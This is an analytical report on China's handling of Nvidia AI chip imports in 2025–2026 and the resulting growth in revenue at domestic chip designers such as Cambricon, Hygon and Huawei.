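Security reviews also help steer public demand toward domestic chips. In May 2026, nine types of Chinese AI chip, including products from Huawei, Alibaba, Biren and Moore Threads, passed a review by a government technology-security agency. According to The Edge Singapore, this opened the way to wider use in sectors with higher security requirements.

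### Permission to import the H200

The H200 was harder for Beijing to reject than the chips it turned down in 2025 because it was much better. Reuters' sources said Chinese companies had ordered more than two million of them by December, at around $27,000 each. Those orders would total at least $54 billion. By 8 January 2026, officials had reportedly asked companies to pause their orders (Nusca, 2026, *China reportedly tells tech firms to pause Nvidia H200 orders*).

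The following week, as Washington issued its formal rule, Chinese customs told the agents who handle import paperwork that H200s could not enter the country. Officials also called technology companies to meetings and instructed them not to buy the chip unless necessary. According to The Standard, one person told Reuters the wording was so severe that it was "basically a ban for now". But officials were also discussing exemptions for universities and for research and development. They didn't tell companies the reasons for the measure or whether it was permanent.

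By the end of the month, officials had softened their position. The Standard's *China gives nod to ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to buy Nvidia's H200* reports that the three companies received conditional approval for more than 400,000 H200s in total, while others joined a queue. Officials were still deciding on the conditions. They had earlier discussed requiring companies to buy a set ratio of domestic chips with each H200 purchase. One source said that the terms were too restrictive and that companies weren't turning their approvals into orders. In May, Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said the company had not yet earned any revenue from the H200 in China.

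In July The Information, citing two unnamed people, reported a new, more limited opening. Officials had told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they would be able to buy some H200s. Each company had to explain how many it needed and why, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). The government hadn't settled on a total, but it might be less than 200,000. Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) reported that a separate source had confirmed to the South China Morning Post that Beijing planned to allow limited purchases.

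The permission was for training. Officials wanted companies to prioritize Chinese chips for inference, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Feng reported that applicants also had to explain why a domestic chip wouldn't meet their needs. The policy suits Chinese chips, which are more competitive in inference than in training. Analysts Feng quoted saw the policy as a compromise that would ease the training bottleneck for a while and give Chinese designers time to improve.

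A total of 200,000 would be less than half of what Beijing had conditionally approved in January and at most a tenth of what companies had ordered. It would still equip 20 clusters of 10,000 chips, the size in the earlier training example. Beijing would find it hard to enforce the distinction between training and inference once companies had the chips, since an H200 can do both. A small quota makes this less of a problem, because companies with few H200s have good reason to save them for training.

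In practice, companies received far fewer than 200,000 chips over the summer. By mid-August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *China allows limited Nvidia H200 shipments* (Goel, 2026). Nvidia's partners, including Lenovo, told customers they could order H200 products again, but even purchases with an American licence needed separate approval from the NDRC.

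Regulators also allowed companies to send H200s to Hong Kong and use them there. Hong Kong lies outside the mainland's customs border, but engineers on the mainland can use computers there remotely. Space and electricity limit how many chips Hong Kong can host. TechRepublic's *ByteDance, Tencent Receive 20,000 Nvidia H200 Shipments Under Relaxed Beijing Rules* (2026) puts the capacity of all Hong Kong's data centres at about 581 megawatts. At 700 watts each, 100,000 H200s would draw 70 megawatts, or 12% of that capacity, not counting cooling and the rest of the servers.

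Beijing still hadn't approved large-scale imports in early November, when Reuters reported the stockpile of about 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong. *Jensen Huang is back, but China’s AI chip crunch is far from* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) describes access to Nvidia chips on the mainland as still uncertain later that month.

### Was there a mandate?

No single order requiring Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips has come to light, although the word "mandate" suggests one. Officials did set firm requirements for some buyers and products. Projects under the rule on state-funded data centres had to use domestic AI chips, and the companies that the Cyberspace Administration of China contacted had to drop the RTX Pro 6000D. Otherwise, officials mostly decided by product, buyer and purpose, and they often changed their minds. In January 2026, for example, they went from a near-ban on the H200 to conditional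 approval for 400,000 of the chips within about two weeks.

Companies' spending plans also suggest that there is no general mandate. Bloomberg Intelligence surveyed 60 executives at Chinese software, finance, manufacturing and retail companies in mid-2026. They were spending 30% of their AI chip budgets on domestic products and planned to raise this to 46% over the next 12 months, according to Gao. Even then, more than half of the money would be left for foreign chips. The survey is small, though, and doesn't focus on the internet companies that buy the most chips and have faced the most direct pressure.

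The internet companies kept ordering from Nvidia too. In October 2026 Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, with a combined list price above $35 billion. The card is a less powerful product that complies with US rules. The orders suggest that the companies didn't think all Nvidia products were off limits. But they don't prove that Beijing would let the cards in, since companies had also ordered two million H200s before customs turned that chip away.

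Beijing's policy is best described as a presumption in favour of domestic chips, with exceptions that a company has to request and justify. This can be nearly as effective as a mandate, because officials don't have to order Tencent to buy from Cambricon if they can withhold the approval Tencent needs to import H200s. Because the rules are unpublished, officials can also more easily relax them when computing power runs short, or tighten them when domestic supply improves. Companies, however, have to plan data centres years ahead without knowing which chips they'll be able to use.

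### What Beijing wants

Chinese officials have cited security more openly than any other motive. It's a plausible motive for government systems, where even a small chance of a foreign shutdown or leak could matter a great deal, but it doesn't explain the whole policy well. A backdoor in the H200 would be as dangerous to ByteDance in a Hong Kong data centre as in one on the mainland, yet regulators let companies use the chip in Hong Kong. They also let some H200s onto the mainland to train the country's most advanced AI models, which are presumably among the things Beijing most wants to protect.

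A desire to protect the domestic chip industry explains these choices better. Chinese officials worried that a flood of American chips would hold back Chinese designers, The Straits Times reported. Every H200 that stays in Hong Kong leaves demand on the mainland that a domestic chip might meet. The timing also fits, because officials moved against the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D in 2025 after concluding that Chinese chips had become comparable, according to the Financial Times. They allowed exceptions for training, where domestic chips weren't good enough.

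Reducing dependence on the US is a related but separate aim. Washington's reversals over the H20 in 2025 showed Chinese buyers how quickly their supply could change, so a domestic chip can be worth having even if it's worse than Nvidia's. Tan Kong Yam, an economist at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, told Kok and colleagues that China had learned not to depend on the goodwill of individual American executives. Tan was referring to Nvidia's Jensen Huang.

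Some observers suspected that Beijing was refusing weaker chips to get better ones. In September 2025 the Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke, writing in the Taipei Times, thought this very plausible and suggested testing it by seeing how Beijing responded if the US loosened its controls on more powerful chips. Three months later Trump offered the H200, and Beijing kept most of the chips out. That counts against bargaining as the main motive, although officials may have been holding out for Blackwell chips. In January 2026 Reuters' sources couldn't tell whether the restrictions were industrial policy, a bargaining tactic or just a sign that officials hadn't decided.

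Beijing publicly says the US is the one restricting trade. Asked about the H200 in July 2026, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington said China wanted cooperation and opposed turning economic and technological issues into weapons. In November, the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures over the new US limits on renting chips abroad (Stanciuc, 2026, *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*). Beijing can consistently object to losing access to Nvidia chips in Malaysia while restricting imports at home, because the chips in Malaysia give Chinese companies computing power without filling mainland data centres that could use domestic chips.

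### Why companies resist

Chinese technology companies have to compete with American AI companies that can buy Nvidia's best chips. According to The Standard, Chinese chips that rival the H20 still lag far behind the H200. A company that trains its next model on weaker chips may release it later or have to make it smaller. Its engineers also have to adapt code written for Nvidia's software. The company bears these disadvantages itself, while its competitors share the benefits of a stronger domestic chip industry.

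Companies don't seem to have defied the guidance openly. They stopped testing the RTX Pro 6000D when the CAC told them to, but kept asking for Nvidia chips and looking for places to use them. According to TechRepublic, one person familiar with the Hong Kong option told the Financial Times that everyone needed the chips but was struggling to find a way to use them there, and hoped the controls would gradually loosen.

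A shortage of Nvidia chips hurts Alibaba and Baidu as buyers but can help them as chip designers. In the same week of September 2025 that the CAC told Alibaba to cancel its RTX Pro 6000D orders, state media reported that the telecom carrier China Unicom would use Alibaba's AI chips in one of its data centres, according to Gordon. AI start-ups such as Moonshot have no chip business to offset their losses. Benjamin Ho, a strategist at Maybank, told Kok and colleagues that such start-ups were the most vulnerable to a shortage because they would have to rent computing power from their rivals.

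## How many Nvidia chips still reach Chinese companies?

Few new Nvidia AI chips reached mainland China legally in 2026. Nvidia's revenue suggests that Chinese buyers paid for fewer than 100,000 licensed H200s, although they had ordered more than two million. They probably got more Nvidia computing power by renting chips in foreign data centres, a practice that a new US rule restricted in November. Chinese companies also ordered millions of weaker Nvidia graphics cards for delivery from 2027. Sellers on an unofficial market offered H200s at several times the official price.

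### Licensed H200s

In early November 2026, two people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for permission to enter the mainland. According to AsiaOne, which carried the story, one person said several major Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s in the previous few months. The Financial Times had reported the same number for ByteDance and Tencent in mid-August, so those two companies probably received few more in the autumn.

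The companies wanted far more chips. Washington had approved 150,000 for Tencent by the end of May, so 10,000 would be about 7% of that number.

Under Secretary Kessler told Congress on 14 July that exports to China, including Hong Kong, had been minimal. If the stockpile figure is right, nearly all of the 600,000 chips must have reached Hong Kong in the next 16 weeks or so, at an average of more than 36,000 a week.

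Nvidia's own figures suggest a much smaller trade. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper data-centre products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. That was about 2% of the $107.6 billion in total data-centre revenue Nvidia reported for the quarter, and about half of what it had earned in China from the weaker H20 in the quarter to April 2025.

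### Why the revenue and the stockpile don't match

At the $27,000 or so that Reuters' sources gave as the price of an H200, $2.4 billion would pay for about 89,000 chips.

| H200s | Number | Value at $27,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| Obtained by large internet companies, if "several" means three to five | 30,000–50,000 | $0.8–1.4 billion |
| Implied by Nvidia's revenue for the quarter | 89,000 | $2.4 billion |
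| Reported in storage in Hong Kong | 600,000 | $16.2 billion |
| Ordered by Chinese companies by December 2025 | More than 2 million | More than $54 billion |

The revenue is too high to have come only from the known deliveries to internet companies. Nvidia may also have sold chips to smaller buyers or for use in Hong Kong data centres, which Beijing allows.

The gap between the revenue and the stockpile is much harder to explain. To earn only $2.4 billion from 600,000 chips, Nvidia would have had to sell them for $4,000 each. A price above $27,000 would make the gap wider. If Nvidia had added the full 25% US tariff, for example, its revenue would correspond to only about 71,000 chips.

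Sales in other quarters can't account for much of it either. As of May, Nvidia had no H200 revenue from China, and based on Kessler's testimony, any large shipments in the quarter that ended in late July had to fit into less than two weeks. Nvidia's forecast for the quarter after October includes no licensed Hopper products.

One possible explanation is that Nvidia hadn't yet counted most of the chips as sold. A company generally records revenue when the customer takes control of the goods, and a Chinese buyer has good reason to wait to do that until it knows customs will let the chips in. Nvidia or its partners might have moved chips to Hong Kong at their own risk. But if the chips came through the United States, as the licence terms require, the tariff on 600,000 of them at $27,000 each would be about $4 billion, more than Nvidia earned from its licensed sales that quarter.

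The stockpile may also be smaller than reported. The number comes from two unnamed people, and it could include chips that Nvidia had set aside for Chinese customers but not yet sent. Some of the chips could also have reached Hong Kong without a licence, in which case Nvidia wouldn't include them in its licensed sales, but it's hard to believe this happened with hundreds of thousands of chips.

Public information isn't enough to reconcile the two figures. Nvidia's revenue figure is more reliable because the company can face legal consequences for misleading investors. Based on that revenue, Nvidia sold an estimated 70,000 to 90,000 H200s, perhaps half of which reached the mainland. The stockpile is better evidence of what Beijing was holding back than of what Chinese companies had bought.

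### Nvidia stops shipping

Kress also said on 17 November that Nvidia was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China. She gave no reason and didn't say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reports that Nvidia left Chinese data-centre revenue out of its forecast for the current quarter.

Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, came closest to an explanation by saying the board recognised that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). That could refer to US policy, Chinese policy or both.

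Nvidia also had a commercial reason to stop sending H200s. If hundreds of thousands were already waiting in Hong Kong, sending more would have made little sense until Beijing let them in. Customers elsewhere were buying everything Nvidia could make, and its data-centre revenue was up 110% from a year earlier.

The halt may not matter much to Chinese buyers in the short term. A stockpile of 600,000 would be almost seven times the number of H200s that Nvidia sold to China in its best quarter, judging by its revenue. Beijing could therefore quickly increase the supply on the mainland by approving imports, even if Nvidia never shipped another H200. If the stockpile is much smaller than reported, the halt cuts off most of this supply.

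### Millions of graphics cards on order

Chinese companies mostly couldn't get the H200, so they turned to a weaker Nvidia product, the RTX Pro 5500. Nvidia launched it in September 2026 as a graphics card for workstations, the powerful desktop computers that engineers and designers use. Buyers don't need the special licence that an H200 requires.

ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million of the cards by 20 October, at about $11,400 each, two people told Reuters. BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026) puts total Chinese orders at more than six million. Total orders had passed ten million by early December, according to a report by The Information summarised in 정's *中, 美 규제 피해 엔비디아 PC용 GPU 대량 확보* (2026).

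The companies wanted the cards mainly for inference. According to 정, ByteDance and others also found in early tests that they could link many cards to run the first and most compute-intensive stage of training for small models. Each card has less memory and processes data more slowly than a data-centre chip, so a company needs more cards and more electricity for the same work.

In 2025, Chinese companies had shown little interest in a similar card, the RTX Pro 6000D, which Beijing also told them to stop buying. *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies were hoping Washington would allow a more powerful card. They also thought the 6000D cost too much for its performance, according to *中 빅테크 "46조원어치 칩 달라"…주문 폭주에 엔비디아도 난감* (권, 2026). By 2026, these buyers were competing for roughly the same level of performance, and the price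 of the 6000D, which Nvidia has since discontinued, had doubled in China.

As of early December, Nvidia hadn't delivered the RTX Pro 5500 orders, and Beijing wasn't known to have blocked them. Nvidia had told customers to expect samples in December and commercial deliveries from the first quarter of 2027. The main obstacle was production. Nvidia told customers and partners that it couldn't guarantee their orders, and one source said partners might get only 5% to 10% of what they asked for.

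Chinese buyers expected to receive about 60,000 Nvidia cards in the four months after early November, or 1% of the six million they had on order, according to a Bloomberg story summarised in Radar Digital's *Nvidia* (2026). One of the main buyers projected internally that total deliveries would reach 700,000 by the end of 2027. That's about 12% of the six million cards on order when it made the projection, and 7% of the ten million on order a month later.

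One of Reuters' sources said Nvidia could make at most three million of the cards in 2027 for the whole world. The Information's figure of six million over one to two years fits that limit if production takes the full two years. Two sources expected Nvidia to use much of its capacity at TSMC for Rubin, the generation of data-centre chips that follows Blackwell. A Rubin chip brings in far more money than a workstation card, so Nvidia has little reason to divert capacity to the Chinese orders.

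Smaller companies face the same uncertainty. On 13 October, a Shenzhen-listed company disclosed an order for 20,000 RTX Pro 5500s, worth about $228 million at the price quoted to large companies. It warned investors that tight supply and foreign technology restrictions could delay or reduce delivery, according to 권.

If Beijing lets the cards in, they could become the largest legal flow of Nvidia hardware into the mainland in 2027, at least in units. They would add less computing power than one would expect from the number of cards.

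### Chips rented abroad

AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026) reports that renting Nvidia computing power in foreign data centres, mostly in Southeast Asia, had become a "crucial workaround" for Chinese developers of advanced models. Renting also gave them access to better chips, such as the Blackwell B200, which has about 2.3 times the arithmetic score of an H200.

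Neither Nvidia nor its Chinese customers publish how many Nvidia chips those customers use abroad, but spending plans give an idea of the scale. Tencent originally planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan ($4.4 billion at about 6.8 yuan to the dollar) on Nvidia chips in 2027, one source told Reuters. That's nearly twice what Nvidia earned from licensed sales to all of China in the only quarter when those sales were substantial. Some of this money may have been for graphics cards in China, but Tencent could hardly have counted on getting H200s into the mainland. Alibaba planned to spend more than Tencent on Nvidia hardware overseas.

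The effects of losing access also suggest that the rented capacity was large. Moonshot AI and Z.AI, two Chinese developers of language models, depended on it. By late November the US restrictions had disrupted their work, and Z.AI was behind schedule on its next flagship model. Moonshot warned that without overseas computing, the time between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year.

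Moonshot is one of China's best-known model developers, and its estimate suggests that most of its computing power was outside the country. If training took up the whole six months, a doubling of that time would mean that the company had lost about half of its computing power. If some of the six months went on work that doesn't need the chips, the loss would be more than half, because the entire delay would come from training. The estimate is Moonshot's own and assumes that it finds no replacement for the lost computing power.

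Nvidia had begun to limit these rentals before the US rule appeared. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported on 9 November that the company was requiring its overseas cloud partners to keep at least 51% of their use non-Chinese. An operator with 10,000 H200s could then rent up to 4,900 of them to Chinese customers. The US rule's threshold of about 760 H200s is far stricter.

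*Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026) reports that after the Commerce Department issued the rule, Nvidia warned customers that they could face lawsuits for serving Chinese clients. The warning may lead some operators to turn away Chinese customers the rule would allow them to serve.

Chinese companies still had some of their rented chips in early December. Existing suppliers have until February 2027 to get a licence, and Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were waiting to see how strictly the US government would enforce the rule. But all three were already moving part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to domestic suppliers. Tencent was considering shifting up to half of what it had planned to spend on renting and buying Nvidia chips and related hardware.

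### The unofficial market

Some Nvidia chips also reach the mainland through intermediaries and indirect routes. Three people told Reuters in November that these shipments of H200s were small, but they didn't give a number. By the end of October, sellers on the mainland were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $880,000) for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier. Servers with Blackwell chips cost more than 20 million yuan.

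That H200 price works out to about $110,000 per chip, four times the $27,000 that Reuters' sources had given for a chip from Nvidia. The comparison overstates the difference, because a server also contains ordinary processors, memory and networking equipment. But eight chips at $27,000 each would cost $216,000, which leaves more than $660,000 for the rest of the server and the sellers' profits.

Prices for single cards were lower. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) describes a notice from 21 October in which China's Northwestern Polytechnical University chose a supplier for two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each (about $64,000), or 2.4 times Nvidia's price. The university's cards are a version that fits into ordinary servers, so the two prices aren't for quite the same product. The notice doesn't show where the cards came from or whether the supplier delivered them.

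Both prices are weak evidence on their own. The server price came from one person and, as EconoTimes points out, was a quote, not a confirmed sale. Prices in such a small market can also jump when a few sellers drop out. Still, both prices and the reported price of Blackwell servers are far above official prices. Downing gives an unofficial price of $2.8 million for a system with Nvidia's B300 chips, close to the Blackwell server price from Reuters' source.

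### How much demand is unmet

Judging by the unofficial prices, some Chinese buyers are willing to pay more than Nvidia charges. In October 2025 the US still barred exports of the H200 to China. A year later the unofficial price had tripled, even though the US had approved hundreds of thousands of chips and a large stock was reportedly waiting next to the mainland. US approval had done little to relieve the shortage because Beijing was keeping most of the chips out.

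The price rise doesn't show how much demand grew, because China's stricter customs checks may have reduced the unofficial supply, which would raise prices even if buyers wanted no more chips than before. The prices also don't show how many H200s Chinese companies would buy at $110,000 each. A university that needs two cards can pay a premium that would be ruinous for a company buying 100,000.

The graphics card orders, by contrast, probably overstate what the companies would buy. A customer that expects to receive 10% of its order has good reason to ask for ten times what it needs. Tencent planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia products in total. That minimum would pay for about 390,000 RTX Pro 5500s, but ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than a million each on average. The orders may cover several years, but Chinese companies probably didn't intend to take all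 ten million cards, which would cost more than $110 billion.

Budgets are a better guide because companies have to fund them. Tencent's plan to spend at least $4.4 billion on Nvidia chips in a single year shows that demand remained large after two years of official discouragement. Companies don't seem able to shift all of that spending to domestic chips. Three people told Reuters that they expected total AI investment by Chinese cloud providers to slow, and one said Tencent would spend less overall in 2027 than in 2026. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said on 19 November that the company might lower its long-term target of 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity. If Chinese chips could fully replace Nvidia's and enough were available, losing access to Nvidia wouldn't give these companies much reason to build less.

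## How much have Chinese chip designers gained?

Chinese AI chip designers sold far more in 2026 than in 2025. Cambricon doubled its first-half revenue to about $890 million, and several smaller companies grew even faster from very low starting points. But these companies are small by industry standards. Huawei, which doesn't publish its AI chip revenue, probably sold five or six times as much as Cambricon, and Nvidia took in more in half a day than Cambricon did in a quarter.

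### Forecasts and results for the first half

The forecasts of early August relied heavily on what the companies had already told investors. CFi.CN expected Cambricon's revenue to rise sharply, Enflame's to quadruple and Moore Threads' to grow by up to 149%. The 149% figure came from Moore Threads, which had forecast first-half revenue of 1.65 to 1.75 billion yuan in a July filing, according to Cao. It then reported 1.736 billion, up 147%. Hygon forecast 8.5 to 9.3 billion yuan and reported 9.1 billion. Chi reported that Enflame estimated growth of 259% to 289%, which would bring revenue to 3.6 to 3.9 times the previous year's.

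On 7 August, Cambricon reported revenue of 5.996 billion yuan, up 108%, and net profit of 2.311 billion yuan, up 123%. This growth came from a substantial base, since its revenue had already increased about 44-fold in the first half of 2025, according to Fortune. Li (2026), in *Cambricon AI chip revenue doubles as China demand surges*, put its gross margin near 55%, which means that producing the goods took about 45 yuan of every 100 yuan in sales and left the rest for research, other costs and profit.

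The results matched the forecasts, but Cambricon's shares fell 6.3% on the next trading day (Zheng, 2026, *Cambricon Slides Even as Chinese AI Chipmaker's First-Half Earnings Double*). The shares had more than doubled between the end of March and the end of June, and the company had warned that they might be too expensive. Its risk notice, *股票交易风险提示公告* (寒武纪 [Cambricon], 2026), put the price on 30 June at 369 times the previous year's earnings, against about 75 for Chinese electronics manufacturers as a group. At that price, investors were already counting on many years of fast growth.

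By 27 October, shares in Cambricon and Hygon had both fallen more than 40% from their summer highs. Ge (2026), in *Chart of the Day*, linked the fall to worries about whether spending on AI would pay off, which also hit makers of memory and optical equipment. Sales at both companies were still growing.

### Did Cambricon's growth slow?

China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmaker Cabricon sees slowing of growth* (2026), summarising a Caixin report, described a "sharp cooldown" at Cambricon, with year-on-year revenue growth falling from about 160% in the first quarter to 76% in the second. Growth recovered to 104% in the third. Events in 2025 explain much of this variation.

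Cambricon's June risk notice gives first-quarter revenue of 2.885 billion yuan, which leaves 3.111 billion for the second quarter. Yicai Global's *Cambricon Announces Record Third-Quarter Results Amid AI Boom* reports third-quarter revenue of 3.531 billion yuan, citing the company's announcement of 23 October. Revenue for the same quarters of 2025 is calculated from the year-on-year growth rates. 华泰证券's *Inventory Levels on the Rise, Focus on New Product Iterations* (2026), a note from the brokerage Huatai Securities, gives revenue for the fourth quarter of 2025.

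| Quarter | 2025 revenue (billion yuan) | 2026 revenue (billion yuan) | Growth on a year earlier | Growth on the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.11 | 2.88 | 160% | 53% |
| Second | 1.77 | 3.11 | 76% | 8% |
| Third | 1.73 | 3.53 | 104% | 14% |
| Fourth | 1.89 | 3.97 needed for the share plan's full target | 110% | 13% |

The 2025 quarters add up to 6.50 billion yuan, which matches the 6.497 billion in Cambricon's preliminary results for the year (寒武纪, *2025年度业绩快报公告*, 2026).

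Cambricon's revenue rose by 59% between the first and second quarters of 2025 and then slipped slightly, so year-on-year comparisons make the second quarter of 2026 look weak and the third look strong. The quarter-on-quarter changes in the last column are more informative. Revenue jumped at the start of 2026, then rose by 8% in the second quarter and 14% in the third. A full year at the pace of those two quarters would bring growth of about 50%, which is fast for most companies but much slower than the year-on-year figures suggest.

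Profit has held up better. Cambricon's third-quarter net profit was 1.404 billion yuan, or about 40% of revenue. The company lost 452 million yuan in 2024 and had its first profitable year in 2025. But its operations used up 84 million yuan in cash in the third quarter, according to Yicai Global. It had been building up inventory, and TrendForce reported that it bought more raw materials in the second quarter because prices were rising.

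### What the staff share plan requires

In July 2026 Cambricon set itself revenue targets that would require much faster growth, as part of a plan to let employees buy up to five million shares at 750 yuan each. 寒武纪's *2026年限制性股票激励计划（草案）摘要公告* (2026), a summary of the draft plan, shows that the first round covers 945 people, or 85% of the staff. The company granted four million shares to 944 of them on 17 August, according to 寒武纪's *关于向2026年限制性股票激励计划激励对象首次授予限制性股票的公告* (2026).

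Employees can buy the shares only if the company meets revenue thresholds and they pass individual reviews. They would pay 750 yuan per share, 163 yuan less than the closing price of 913 yuan on 27 October. The average recipient could buy about 4,200 shares, for a gain of around 690,000 yuan ($100,000) at that closing price. If the price fell below 750 yuan, the right to buy would be worth nothing.

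The thresholds appear in 寒武纪's *2026年限制性股票激励计划实施考核管理办法* (2026), the plan's assessment rules. All thresholds after the first are cumulative. If revenue reaches the full target, employees can buy all the shares due for that period, subject to their reviews. If revenue falls between the lower threshold and the target, they can buy 80%, and if it falls below the lower threshold, they can buy none.

| Period | Lower threshold (billion yuan) | Full target (billion yuan) | Revenue the final year must add to meet each full target exactly (billion yuan) | Growth on the year before |
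|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10.8 | 13.5 | 13.5 | 108% |
| 2026–2027 | 32.4 | 40.5 | 27.0 | 100% |
| 2026–2028 | 80 | 100 | 59.5 | 120% |

The 2026 target is within reach. Cambricon had revenue of 9.526 billion yuan in the first nine months, so it needs another 3.974 billion in the fourth quarter, 13% more than it made in the third. The lower threshold requires another 1.274 billion, which Cambricon would miss only if its sales collapsed. The 2026 test applies only to employees who weren't in the company's previous share plan, from 2023, and the others face their first test in 2027.

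The later targets are far more demanding. Revenue of 27 billion yuan in 2027 would mean an average of 6.75 billion a quarter, nearly twice the third-quarter figure. The 2028 target would require almost 15 billion a quarter, more than four times as much. If Cambricon instead meets the 2026 target and then grows by 50% a year, roughly its pace since the spring, it would take in about 20 billion yuan in 2027 and 30 billion in 2028. The two-year total of 34 billion would just pass the lower threshold, but the three-year total of 64 billion would fall well short of the 80 billion needed for any shares in the last round.

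Six senior executives and two other people also face a profit test. Cambricon's net profit, excluding the cost of the share awards, must be at least four times its 2025 level in 2027 and six times in 2028. If it misses the target, they lose half their shares for that year. The reported 2025 profit was 2.06 billion yuan, so the targets are roughly 8.2 billion and 12.4 billion yuan. Those profits would be 31% of the 2027 revenue target and 21% of the 2028 one, below the 39% of revenue that Cambricon kept as profit in the first nine months of 2026. The plan therefore leaves room for the company to cut prices or pay more for manufacturing as it grows.

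Brokers disagreed widely about how fast Cambricon would grow. In February, 张, 林 and 王 (2026), analysts at Huatai, forecast revenue of 16.9 billion yuan for 2026 and 40.8 billion for 2027. In April, 孙 and 王 (2026) forecast 14.6 billion for 2026, 23.7 billion for 2027 and 36.7 billion for 2028. Their three-year total of 74.9 billion is less than the plan's lower threshold. Both forecasts for 2026 now look too high. To reach 16.9 billion, Cambricon would need fourth-quarter revenue more than double that of the third quarter.

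According to the assessment rules, the targets are neither a forecast nor a promise to investors. Yicai Global reported that Cambricon still cited the 100 billion yuan target when it discussed its prospects in October. Management presumably thinks the target is achievable, since an unreachable one would do little to motivate or keep staff. But reaching it depends on production that Cambricon doesn't yet have.

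### The other listed companies

Among the other listed designers in the table below, only Hygon was clearly profitable. It also had the highest revenue, but that includes sales of its CPUs. The growth figures for Moore Threads and Biren are very high mainly because the companies sold very little in the periods used for comparison.

| Company and profitability | Period in 2026 | Revenue (billion yuan) | Growth on a year earlier | Revenue a year earlier (billion yuan) |
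|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hygon: profit of 1.8 billion yuan in the first half | First half | 9.1 | 67% | 5.5 |
| | Third quarter | 5.9 | 46% | 4.1 |
| Moore Threads: loss of 12 million yuan in the first half | First half | 1.74 | 147% | 0.70 |
| | Third quarter | 1.55 | 1,774% | 0.08 (tiny base) |
| MetaX: loss of 99 million yuan in the first quarter | First quarter | 0.56 | 75% | 0.32 |
| | Third quarter | 1.5 | 367% | 0.32 |
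| Biren: loss of about 380 million yuan in the first half | First half | 1.24 | 1,998% | 0.06 (tiny base) |

Biren's results show how misleading these percentages can be. Tom's Hardware's *China's AI accelerator supplier Biren posts 2,000% year-over-year revenue growth* gives revenue of $183.9 million for the first half of 2026, against about $8.7 million a year earlier. But Biren's revenue for all of 2025 was $154 million, so it earned about $145 million in the second half of that year. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was about 26% higher than that.

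Moore Threads' revenue can vary a lot from quarter to quarter because it depends on deliveries of large computing clusters. It fell to about 83 million yuan in the third quarter of 2025, from an average of 350 million in the previous two quarters. Still, its revenue of 1.55 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2026 nearly matched that of the whole first half. The company is also close to breaking even. Its loss fell from 271 million yuan in the first half of 2025 to 12 million a year later, Caixin Global reported, although it still spent 44% of its revenue on research and development.

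MetaX's growth accelerated during the year. Peddie (2026) reported in *Cambricon doubles revenue on domestic AI demand* that MetaX lost 98.8 million yuan on revenue of 562 million in the first quarter. By the third quarter, revenue had risen to 1.5 billion yuan, according to Zhang. Enflame's growth rate, like Biren's, was inflated by a small base. It reported growth of 1,475% for the first quarter but expected less than 300% for the half-year.

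Hygon is growing more slowly, but from a base of billions of yuan. The company attributes its growth to the AI industry and customers' demand for better Chinese chips. But its contract liabilities, mostly money that customers pay before delivery, fell from 2 billion yuan at the start of the year to 12 million yuan at the end of September, Ge reported. Hygon has delivered nearly everything customers had paid for in advance, and they haven't made new prepayments to replace the old ones. This removes one sign of future sales, though orders may not be falling, because customers can order without paying ahead.

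The half-year figures for Hygon and MetaX are unaudited, according to the companies' own reports, *2026年半年度报告摘要* (海光信息, 2026) and *2026年半年度报告* (沐曦股份, 2026).

Several of these companies have recently sold shares to the public. Moore Threads joined Shanghai's STAR Market, a stock exchange board for technology companies, on 5 December 2025, and MetaX listed in Shanghai the same month. Both also plan to list in Hong Kong. Biren listed in Hong Kong and published its first results as a listed company in March 2026. Enflame has applied to join the STAR Market, and 燧原科技's *首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市申请文件的审核问询函之回复报告* (2026) contains its answers to questions the exchange sent in February. For the companies still losing money, share sales can pay for new chips that current sales don't cover.

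### How much does Huawei sell?

Huawei is the largest Chinese supplier. Its shares aren't listed and it doesn't report AI chip sales separately, but those sales can be estimated from the number of chips it ships. The research firm IDC counted 572,000 Huawei AI chips shipped in China in the first half of 2026, or 28% of the market, according to Zhang. Cambricon had 5%. These figures imply a total market of about two million chips, of which Cambricon supplied roughly 100,000.

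Cambricon's revenue of 6.0 billion yuan therefore works out to about 60,000 yuan ($8,900) per chip. If Huawei earned the same amount per chip, its sales were about 34 billion yuan ($5.1 billion) in six months. Cambricon's revenue per chip was similar in 2025, at 56,000 yuan, based on IDC's estimate that it shipped 116,000 chips that year. IDC estimated that Huawei shipped about 812,000, which at the same revenue per chip would bring its sales to roughly 45 billion yuan.

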